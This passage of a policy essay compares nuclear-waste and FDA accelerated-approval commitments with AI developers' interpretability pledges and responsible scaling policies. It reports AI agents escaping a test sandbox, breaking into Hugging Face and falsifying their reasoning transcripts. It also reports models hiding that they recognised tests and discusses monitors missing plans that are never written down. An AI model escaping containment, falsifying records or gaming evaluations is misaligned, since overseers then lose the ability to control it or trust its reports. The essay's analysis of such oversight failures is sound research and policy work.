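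The law requires a demonstrated and approved disposal method, though not a working repository, and the state's energy commission decides whether one exists. In 1978 the commission found none. Two utilities challenged the law, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld the law because it accepted that the state's purpose was economic. A plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to close early or face unpredictable costs, and customers would pay for it.

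Plants already under construction went ahead, but California has approved none since. Its officials never had to extend a deadline, because no plant could be approved just because time had passed. But the law did not bring a repository any closer, because the state had no power over the Department of Energy. It is also hard to say how much harm the law did. Utilities nationwide stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, largely because reactors were expensive and demand for electricity was weak, so California might have built few of them anyway. If it would have built many, it has burned a lot of gas in their place.

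### Selling a drug while the trial runs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordinarily approves a drug once trials show that it helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, it created a faster route called accelerated approval. A company can use this route if its drug treats a serious illness, appears to offer an advantage over existing treatments, and improves a surrogate, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients actually benefit.

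Accelerated approval can work very well. The leukaemia drug imatinib, sold as Gleevec, reached patients this way in 2001, and later evidence confirmed a large benefit. Some people who took it early would probably have died waiting for the usual trials to finish.

Other companies were slow to deliver their trials. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Companies had not completed the trials for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs whose trials were overdue.

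An overdue promise becomes harder to enforce as more people rely on the product. In 1996 the FDA gave accelerated approval to midodrine, a drug for patients whose blood pressure falls sharply when they stand up. In 2010 the FDA proposed to withdraw it because the required studies still had not confirmed a benefit. Patients and doctors protested, and midodrine stayed on sale.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff's *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024) covers 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown that 20 of the 46 (43%) extended life or improved its quality, yet the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval. Ten had been withdrawn, and seven were still unresolved.

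The 43% and the 63% differ because the FDA often accepts another indirect measure as confirmation. Of the 48 uses it converted between 2013 and 2023, it based 40% on longer survival and 44% on a longer time before the cancer grew or the patient died. The FDA can defend this, since delaying the disease may itself matter to patients and survival can take many years to measure. But a patient who hears that a drug has been confirmed may well assume it helps people live longer.

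### Makena

Makena, a hormone injection, was meant to prevent premature birth in women who had previously had a premature baby. The main evidence was a trial of 463 women, reported in *Prevention of Recurrent Preterm Delivery by 17 Alpha-Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate* (Meis et al., 2003). About 36% of the women who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. The FDA granted Makena accelerated approval in February 2011, treating fewer early births as a surrogate for healthier babies.

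The confirmatory trial began enrolling women in 2009, before the approval, but took about nine years to finish recruiting. Once the drug was on sale, American women had little reason to risk getting a placebo, and about three-quarters of the participants came from other countries. Blackwell and colleagues published the results in *17-OHPC to Prevent Recurrent Preterm Birth in Singleton Gestations* (2020). Among 1,708 women, 11.0% of those on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on placebo. Serious illness or death among the newborns was no rarer with the drug either, at 5.6% compared with 5.0% with placebo.

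The company knew the outcome by March 2019, but Makena stayed on the market for another four years. That October, the FDA's outside advisers voted only 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the manufacturer used its right to a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The manufacturer argued that the women in the second trial had been at much lower risk than those in the first, so the drug might still help the Americans who needed it most. The point was serious, since only 22% of the second trial's placebo group gave birth before 37 weeks. But it still had to be tested in another trial, and the advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on sale in the meantime. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023.

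For about eight years, until March 2019, Makena's seller could truthfully say that a trial was under way. The approval continued after that because the procedure for withdrawing it was so slow.

### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the rules in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, or within a set time afterwards. By the date of approval, the agency must specify the conditions of the trial, which can include enrolment targets, milestones and a completion date. In draft guidance in January 2025, the agency said it would generally consider a trial under way only if the trial had a target completion date, had started enrolling patients and was progressing well enough to suggest it would finish on time.

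Companies must report their progress every 180 days, and the FDA publishes information from the reports. A company that does not pursue its trial with due diligence breaks the law and may lose the approval. The Act also replaced the formal hearing with a shorter procedure. The company receives an explanation, can meet the FDA's commissioner or a deputy, and can appeal in writing. The public can also comment.

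The FDA first used this procedure against Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug it had approved in February 2021. The confirmatory trial had raised fears that the drug shortened patients' lives. The FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and made its final decision in February 2024, seven months later, compared with thirty months for Makena. Pepaxto was an easier case, because the company had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021 and few patients depended on it. The reform also lets the FDA decide whether to require confirmatory trials to start early.

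### Why some promises had more force than others

A confirmatory trial can fail visibly. Blackwell and colleagues fixed in advance what they would measure, so the manufacturer could dispute what the result meant but could not deny that there was one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission promised only "reasonable assurance", and nothing could have shown that it lacked this until 2009 arrived. After the Commission replaced that date with "when necessary", a missed deadline could no longer show it either.

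The Commission was also judging whether its own confidence was justified. It couldn't make the Department of Energy dig a repository, and if it stopped licensing, the utilities would suffer for the department's failure. It therefore had a strong incentive to stay confident, and it considered the possibility of failure only when outsiders went to court and the court required it to. The FDA is better placed because the company that makes the promise is the one that would lose the permission. But the FDA still depends on that company to run the trial, and its record on cancer drugs suggests that it can be too willing to accept weak evidence.

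Starting the research before granting permission only partly protects it. Makena's trial had already started when the drug was approved, but approval then drew away many of the participants it needed. An enrolment target is a better safeguard than a start date because it shows whether the research can still finish once the product is on sale. Outsiders can also check enrolment every six months, long before they have to judge whether a missed deadline reflects good or bad faith.

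Permission can be much harder to take back than to grant. Patients already relied on midodrine by the time the FDA wanted to withdraw it, and a court that cancelled the nuclear permissions granted in the 1970s would have shut two working power stations. California avoided this problem by not granting permission in advance. The FDA has partly avoided it since 2022 by setting the terms of the follow-up trial before sales begin and by shortening the process for withdrawing approval.

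### Where the comparison with AI fails

Disposing of nuclear waste is an engineering task. The Commission said in 1990 that a repository required no major breakthrough, and in 2014 that existing technology was enough. It could point to work in other countries and to a plant in New Mexico for waste from the weapons programme. But the United States lacked a place whose people would accept the waste, and the Commission was wrong about when a repository would be available. Interpretability researchers have no assurance that known methods can solve their problem, so a developer has less basis for "reasonable confidence" than the Commission had.

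Statisticians can work out beforehand how many patients a confirmatory trial needs, and if enough enrol, it will nearly always show something useful, even if the result is unfavourable. Interpretability research can run for ten years without showing whether a model is safe, and there is no agreed test for when it is finished. The closest is an auditing game, in which researchers look for flaws planted in a model, but planted flaws are a surrogate for natural ones. The FDA had decades of medical evidence behind its choice of surrogates for cancer drugs, yet fewer than half of the drugs in Liu and colleagues' older group went on to show a clear benefit. Nobody has comparable evidence about planted flaws.

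An AI developer may also replace its model several times before researchers have explained the first one, and then has to show that what they learned still applies to the current model. This problem did not arise with Makena, because the drug that failed its trial in 2019 was the same hormone that the FDA had approved in 2011.

Patients who take an unconfirmed drug may benefit from it themselves and can discuss the risk with a doctor. Many of the people an opaque model could harm have neither advantage, and are more like people who live near a nuclear plant.

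An AI developer's promise should be easier to enforce in one respect than a promise about nuclear waste. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can switch it off within a day, whereas spent fuel stays dangerous even if the regulator revokes the reactor's licence. But if the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

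## What AI developers promised and what they have delivered

AI developers have mostly made their interpretability pledges in blog posts and on company web pages. They choose the wording and the dates, and they report on the results themselves, whereas a drug company owes its confirmatory trial to a regulator that can take the drug off the market. OpenAI and Anthropic have published pledges specific enough for outsiders to check, at least in part. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave no date, but it has written frankly about what did not work.

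### OpenAI and a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The team's plan included automatically searching a model's internals for signs of problems. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027, but acknowledged that it might fail. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over that period.

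OpenAI presented the solution as a goal and the computing power as a commitment. It controlled the computing power, so it could not blame a failure to provide it on the difficulty of the science.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it received far less than 20%, out of an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the total in the fourth. The table shows how much difference the calculation makes, counting one year's use of all the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 as 100 units.

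| Reading of the pledge | Owed over four years | Owed by mid-May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each year | 80 units | About 17 units |
| 5% in each year | 20 units | About 4 units |
| 2% for three years, then 14% | 20 units | Under 2 units |

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after about ten months. OpenAI had clearly broken its word if it owed 17 units by then, but it may have been on schedule if it owed fewer than 2. The promise also covered only computing power "secured to date", so the amount was fixed at the level of July 2023. If OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold by the fourth year, 5 units would be only 0.5% of it.

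Sutskever and Leike left that month. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that products had taken priority over safety. OpenAI said it was moving the work into its other research groups. That summer it told US senators that it had always intended the 20% for safety work across the company, not for a single team.

This record can be read fairly generously. The four years are not over, and OpenAI did hire a team, which published research. In June 2024 the company released some of the team's interpretability work, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features trained on GPT-4. The team's break-up followed the board's attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which Sutskever had at first supported. A quarrel among the leaders may explain the break-up better than any decision to abandon the research.

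But OpenAI had promised the computing power for one named problem, and "safety work" can cover much else, such as stopping today's chatbot from giving dangerous advice. After journalists reported a shortfall, OpenAI kept the 20% figure but described its purpose more broadly. I find the critics more persuasive about the computing power, because yearly figures would settle the matter and only OpenAI can supply them. None of this shows that OpenAI was insincere in July 2023, since it may have changed its mind later.

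OpenAI still has an interpretability team, and one of its members, Leo Gao, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that researchers should keep trying to understand neural networks fully. He thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working, which matters because future models may differ greatly from today's. He points to small models that OpenAI built with very few internal connections. In 2022, researchers needed more than 1,500 of the channels that carry information between words to explain one simple behaviour in an ordinary model. In OpenAI's small models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of similar complexity.

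Gao acknowledges that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that researchers can devise, and he concedes that full understanding may be impossible. The next goal he mentions is an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a model from 2018. He also says that the essay is his personal opinion, so it does not commit OpenAI to anything. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes talks that OpenAI held in 2026 about buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability company. The talks suggest that Altman is interested in the subject, but they do not commit OpenAI to anything either.

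### Google DeepMind changes course

Gao was defending an aim that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had just given up. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are tools used to look for recognisable concepts in a model. A sparse autoencoder approximates the model's internal values by combining a few entries from a very large dictionary. Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so an accurate approximation does not show that the dictionary matches those concepts.

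In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on the team, tried the method on a practical task, detecting when someone using Google's Gemma model wanted help with something harmful. They compared it with a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each of the model's internal values. They expected a detector that relied on a few well-chosen concepts to pick up fewer accidental patterns than the probe, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 of a different sort, including new jailbreaks and requests that only looked harmful, such as one that quoted a dangerous question but asked for synonyms of its key words.

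The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not learn even the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, and further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder helped the researchers notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which a detector could have relied on. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such flaws in data with simpler methods too. Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in autoencoders, and the team made them a lower priority.

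Sam Marks of Anthropic disagreed, arguing that the experiment is only weak evidence about autoencoders in particular, because even one that broke down a model's internal values perfectly might not yield a better detector of harmful intent. A probe needs clean examples of what it is meant to detect, and he thinks interpretability is most valuable where nobody can collect them. He also concluded that each time an ordinary method does a job as well as an interpretability tool, there is a little less reason to think interpretability as a whole is needed. Nanda replied that this was one of many disappointments that had changed his mind. He wrote that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them.

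On 1 December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and had turned to "pragmatic interpretability". This means starting with a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, finding a measurable version of it in today's models, and trying the simplest methods first.

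The team gave several reasons. Complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, and progress towards it, including the team's own, had been disappointing. Autoencoders lose some information when they reconstruct a model's internal values, and this error showed no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a model to see what it does, other parts often compensate and spoil the experiment. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, large models reasoning at length and acting in complicated settings. The team also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, preferably within two to five, in case very powerful AI arrives that soon.

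Their main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on the company's usual tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern in the model's internal numerical values that went with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers only partly understood what was happening inside the model. The pattern that worked best came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders did no better after years of investment.

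After interviewing Nanda, the podcast host Robert Wiblin wrote that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. The team's own announcement is more cautious. It describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and one that others may reasonably keep making.

Some researchers fear that the pragmatic approach will displace work on understanding models. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay, argues that once interpretability methods have to beat ordinary ones on a measured task, researchers will keep whatever scores well, whether or not it explains anything. Others doubt that the ambitious aim was ever coherent. One commenter on Gao's essay pointed out that a large model contains far more detail than any person could hold in mind, and that answering even one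 question about it with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else.

DeepMind's announcement is hard to fault as scientific conduct. The team published results that made its past work look less valuable, named its mistakes, and told other researchers what to avoid. It had also never offered its research as an excuse for releasing Google's models. But anyone at Google who claimed that the company would one day fully understand Gemini would now have to explain why its own specialists had stopped trying to.

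### Anthropic's retired goal

In February 2026, ten months after Amodei's essay, Anthropic set itself a more modest goal than the one for 2027. The goal, due on 1 October 2026, was to check more systematically that Claude follows its "constitution", the document in which Anthropic describes how the model should behave. It was included in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals that Anthropic publishes partly to make its departments work together on them.

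The goal included regular assessments of Claude's behaviour using both interpretability and other methods. In the text set on 19 February, preserved in *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic said it would aim to use interpretability in a way that produced "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". This at least addresses what interpretability has to add to ordinary testing, which the 2027 goal leaves open. But Anthropic committed only to aim for this, and did not say how much signal would be meaningful.

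The company did say how likely it thought success was, expressing high confidence in most of the assessments but only "moderate confidence" in the parts that involved interpretability. It warned that applying these techniques to a new model might take longer than the time available before release. Marušić and Liberman would approve of the company disclosing these doubts more than seven months before the date.

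Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" on 19 October, eighteen days after it was due, saying it was considering which goals work best for alignment. The company said that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, and that every recent system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, included interpretability evidence. It said it had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It had tried checking samples of Claude's training data against the constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

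That account leaves out whether interpretability produced the promised signal. A finding from inside the model can appear in a system card even if it only confirms what testers already knew from the model's answers. The omission is more noticeable because Anthropic set a clear benchmark for another goal on the same list and published the result. It had pledged, again with moderate confidence, to build an automated system by January 2027 that would match its paid outside testers at finding jailbreaks. In October it announced that the system had beaten the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other.

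Anthropic (2026) says in the roadmap's introduction that its goals may change as it learns more, but that it will try to avoid making them less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". The change to the training-data check looks legitimate, since the company tried the check and found it useless. The tests on misaligned models look more like a failure to execute, because Anthropic did fewer than it meant to and gave no reason. For interpretability, it is impossible to tell whether the company met its own standard.

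My guess is that Anthropic had more success than its announcement conveys. Before the company set the goal, the work on Sonnet 4.5 had shown that interpretability could uncover misbehaviour that ordinary tests missed. The difficult part was probably doing this thoroughly for each new model before its release. If so, readers would have learned more from a list of the models for which the company managed this and those for which it ran out of time than from the word "retired".

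Anthropic has not replaced its old alignment goal with a new dated one. The only firm commitment left from the old goal is to keep the public constitution up to date. Yet Anthropic's roadmap still lists systematic alignment audits among the things the company expects to have in place by the time its AI can do the work of large teams of top researchers. The company considers it plausible that its AI will reach that level as soon as early 2027, which is weeks away as of December 2026.

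### From full understanding to near-term use

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change much like DeepMind's. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had long worked mainly towards fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it had moved most of its effort to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after it happens. It still does some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

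Nanda's team at DeepMind was disappointed with what the ambitious programme had produced, while Lindsey puts more emphasis on how much other people at Anthropic now need his team's help. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide things they were not allowed to do. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so, and Lindsey's team has put a lot of work into answering them.

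If anything, this change makes the 2027 goal easier to reach, because Amodei wrote about detecting problems and the team is now working on detection. But it weakens the defence that a developer's present ignorance is excusable because people will understand these systems later. That defence requires somebody to be working towards that understanding, and at two of the three companies, the main interpretability team now puts most of its effort elsewhere.

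Full understanding might still come as a by-product, from Gao's programme, or from AI systems that do the research themselves, but these are forecasts, and nobody has promised any of them.

### What the tools can do in late 2026

Some of the recent progress is considerable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal values into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of the values, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the values from that description alone. Training the two together teaches the first to include the information the second needs.

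Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings by other methods. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Because the descriptions are in plain language, a safety team can read them without specialist training. However, the training does not require a description to be true, only to help the second copy. According to the critical essay on pragmatic interpretability, the first copy can invent thoughts the model never had, and nobody can trace which part of the internal values led to which part of the description.

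Some researchers now doubt the old view that single neurons commonly mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that most neurons are understandable on their own. He estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one openly available model have one main function, counting positive and negative values separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous commentator testingthewaters (2026), summarises related results from Goodfire. Goodfire's researchers removed 92% of the neurons' activity in one type of model, starting with the weakest, and the model's error at predicting text rose by only 2.9%. Automatically written descriptions of what a neuron does also helped to predict when it would activate.

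If these findings hold up, researchers may be able to read a model's working parts directly, without first building a dictionary that loses information. That would remove one of DeepMind's reasons for pessimism but not the others, because understanding each part of a model may not be enough to predict what the whole model will do. As testingthewaters points out, it also matters which texts Goodfire used. Safety researchers care most about unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks and nonsense, and about companies' private models, which may have a different design. The commentator suggests asking whether a description of the neurons helps us predict what a model will do better than reading the prompt does. Earlier tools failed a similar test when Karvonen and colleagues tried them on natural behaviour.

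Much of the progress has come in smaller steps. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey used *Circuits Updates* to present an improved "lens", a tool for identifying the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The improvement comes mainly from ignoring data that had been adding noise. The researchers ask readers to treat the work like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

Meanwhile, the problem is getting harder because models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, and a monitor that reads written reasoning cannot detect a plan that never appears there. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

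An invented example shows how interpretability can improve while oversight gets worse. Suppose a model writes down 90% of its harmful plans, and a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 80% of those, or 72% of all harmful plans. The next model writes down only 60%, so the same monitor catches 48%. The developer then adds an interpretability tool that finds 30% of the plans the monitor misses. This raises the total by almost 16 percentage points, to about 64%, which is still below the original 72%. The developer could truthfully report that interpretability had gone from contributing nothing to contributing about a quarter of all detections, even though its models had become harder to oversee.

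An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how much investigators still depend on what models write. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they relied on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and on messages the agents had left on a shared board. The agents had looked into ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

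Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's own 51 pages and found that neither contains the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". The investigators could not question the main model involved because OpenAI told them it was no longer available. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. That is a good reason to run the monitor, but it is not evidence that the monitor would catch a model that leaves its plans out of its written reasoning. Henry acknowledges that the tools for examining a model's internals over such a long and complicated episode are still at an early stage, so the lack of such analysis may not have been simple neglect.

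Anthropic's team has taken part in investigations of similar incidents involving Claude, so investigators can at least obtain interpretability evidence in some such cases. It is harder to say how much that evidence changed the conclusions. These investigations start from a known incident, whereas the 2027 goal requires a method that finds problems nobody has noticed.

Anthropic has not missed that goal, because the deadline has not passed on either reading of "by 2027". The company can do much more than it could in April 2025. It routinely uses interpretability on its new models, and has caught some things that ordinary tests missed. But the results from *AuditBench* and from Karvonen and colleagues still fall far short of "reliably" detecting "most" problems. In February 2026 Anthropic had only moderate confidence that interpretability would add something meaningful by October. Reliably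 detecting most problems is much harder, so an outsider should be less confident of that, even with the extra months. If the deadline is the end of December 2026, I expect Anthropic to miss it. If it is the end of 2027, much depends on how much AI systems speed up the research.

### Signs of bad faith

On the first three of the five signs of bad faith, which are spending, disclosure and changes of target, the companies' records differ.

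| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Promised a figure and, according to Fortune's sources, fell far short | Pledged no amount | Pledged no amount |
| Disclosure | Former staff and journalists revealed the shortfall | Researchers published their own negative results | Company kept the original wording public and reported 18 days after the date |
| Targets | 20% for superintelligence alignment became 20% for safety | Full reverse-engineering became useful applications, with reasons | Goal retired, with no dated successor |

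OpenAI's record looks worst on all three, but the evidence about its spending comes mostly from unnamed people, some of whom may have left on bad terms. Internal budgets would show whether other safety teams received the missing computing power and whether anyone at OpenAI had planned to supply it. The second fact would distinguish an insincere promise from one the company later abandoned. Without those budgets, I think OpenAI probably broke its commitment on any natural reading, but I can't tell whether the commitment was sincere.

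DeepMind shows the fewest signs of bad faith, partly because it promised the least. This is a weakness of judging companies by their pledges, since a developer that never mentions interpretability cannot break a promise about it. Such a developer also cannot excuse its opaque models by pointing to a promise to understand them later.

Anthropic has a good record on disclosure. Anyone can compare the retired goal with the company's account of it. In May 2026, when Anthropic postponed part of a security project on the same list, it announced the delay ten days before the deadline and explained that it had moved the staff to more urgent work. It has been vaguer about interpretability. The company could remove most of the doubt by publishing which problems in each recent model it found only by examining the model's internals. Outsiders also know too little about the interpretability team's budget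 to judge the company's spending.

All three companies' models reach far more people than in 2023 and increasingly act on their own, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Tolerating an opaque chatbot in 2023 does not automatically justify tolerating opaque agents that can break into other companies' computers. These changes prove little about anyone's motives.

None of the companies set itself a penalty for delay. OpenAI did not say what it would stop doing if the Superalignment team did not get its computing power, and it kept releasing models after the team had gone. Anthropic's roadmap set no consequence for missing the October date, and the company released Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

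## Making further scaling conditional on interpretability progress

A developer could penalize itself for delay by making a conditional commitment like the one in California's reactor law. It could not continue scaling (training ever more capable models) until interpretability research achieved a stated result. The idea dates back to at least 2023, and Anthropic had a similar policy until February 2026.

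### How a conditional commitment works

Suppose a developer promises not to start training a larger model until outside auditors can find 80% of the serious flaws planted in its newest one. The plan to train a larger model is the commitment's trigger, the 80% score is the required result, and the auditors are the judge. Under the stop clause, training does not begin without that result. There may also be an escape clause listing circumstances in which the developer may go ahead anyway, such as when a rival already has.

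Under an ordinary pledge, a developer keeps scaling unless somebody shows that it should stop, so every delay and every dispute about wording works in its favour. A conditional commitment reverses this default by requiring the developer to stop unless it can produce the required interpretability result. Its managers then have a financial reason to fund the research properly. They have just as strong a reason to want an easier test, so they should not set it.

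### What a stop clause is worth

In the earlier example, each year of using an opaque model brought a net loss of 4 units. Over five years, deployment was worth +16 if understanding arrived after two years and −20 if it never did, so the developer needed a 56% chance of understanding arriving on time to break even.

Now add a stop clause under which the developer withdraws the model if understanding has not come after two years. A miss then costs 2 × (−4) = −8, and deployment breaks even when

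16*p* − 8(1 − *p*) = 0,

which gives *p* = 8/24, or about 33%. The developer also can't ask for two more years, so the loss ends at 8 units instead of reaching 24 after three failures.

A developer that would stop can therefore defend deployment with a much lower chance of delivering, but only if outsiders believe it would stop. If they think there is only an even chance that the developer would withdraw the model, the expected loss from failing to deliver is 14 units and the required chance of delivery rises to 47%. A generous escape clause also raises the required chance, because it lets the developer keep selling the model in more circumstances.

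These savings come from withdrawing the model already in use. A commitment that covers only the next, larger model leaves the present one on sale, still opaque and losing 4 units a year. Such a commitment stops the risk from growing, which may matter more in the long run, but it does little to excuse what the developer is doing now.

### Where the idea came from

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a standard of this kind early in the debate, in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). He welcomed behavioural tests for finding out what a model can do, but had a fundamental concern about using them to judge whether it is aligned, meaning that it has the aims its developers intended. He wanted evaluators to examine why the developer thought it understood the model well enough not to worry. The standard would become stricter as models became more capable, and he hoped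 it would direct a huge amount of effort into understanding them.

Hubinger also recognised that the test would be hard to write. Evaluators could ask a developer to predict how its model will behave in new situations, but accurate predictions on ordinary tasks might not carry over to dangerous ones. Evaluators might be unable to test the dangerous tasks, because a model could misbehave only when it sees something no tester can produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. Another option was causal scrubbing, in which researchers swap out the parts of a computation that their explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the behaviour stays the same. But they have to choose which inputs to check, and an explanation that works on average over those inputs can still fail in the rare case that matters.

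Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safety and security measures that each one required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the measures in place before reaching the next level. Most of these measures were safeguards, such as protection against theft, but Anthropic said when it announced the policy that a later level might require it to use interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. It had not yet written the requirements for that level.

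This was as close as Anthropic came to Hubinger's proposal. By April 2025, Amodei was predicting only that scans would probably be a key part of how the company tests and deploys its most capable models.

### Version 3.0 and the case for it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (24 February 2026) dropped the company's commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends the whole industry do to keep catastrophic risk low. It says it cannot commit to following the stricter industry recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

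Interpretability remains one part of Anthropic's alignment assessments under the new policy. In its recommendations, Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe, but doesn't require any particular interpretability result. In an appendix, it keeps a narrower commitment to delay development when it has a significant lead, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or has used up the lead. According to the policy history in Anthropic (2026), version 3.1 made explicit in April that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, though this doesn't oblige it to pause.

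Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting and defended it in a personal essay. He had helped to devise such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. Getting one company to pause alone was never a central aim. The original proposal suggested an escape clause for a company that had tried everything else and whose rivals posed unacceptable risks. The company could continue if it told its staff, board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a firmer promise.

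Karnofsky first argues that a rigid commitment can bind a company to the wrong thing. The old policy led Anthropic to work hard on limiting how much data can leave its systems, to make a model's weights harder to steal. He considers this a reasonable bet but worries that it drew attention from many dull improvements that would have protected the company more broadly. People who think a rule is unreasonable also tend to follow its letter and ignore its purpose.

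Karnofsky also argues that distant requirements gave the company poor incentives. The policy worked well when the target was hard but reachable. It got many departments to work together to stop jailbreaks that could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons, and he doubts that Anthropic would have managed this otherwise. The next levels would have required Anthropic to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years. He saw no way to do that without a pause, possibly lasting years, or something equally drastic. Staff could try long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the models were still far from that level. They were also under enormous pressure to conclude that the models had not reached it. Karnofsky doesn't think that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure himself.

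Karnofsky is wary of a company pausing alone because he expects a long period in which it can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince anyone that it is high. Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that its models would help people make such weapons. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that stopped during such a period would look alarmist, and some rivals would use its absence to raise money and hire staff. He also thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a truce. He can imagine cases where stopping alone would be right, but not a rule that would identify them in advance.

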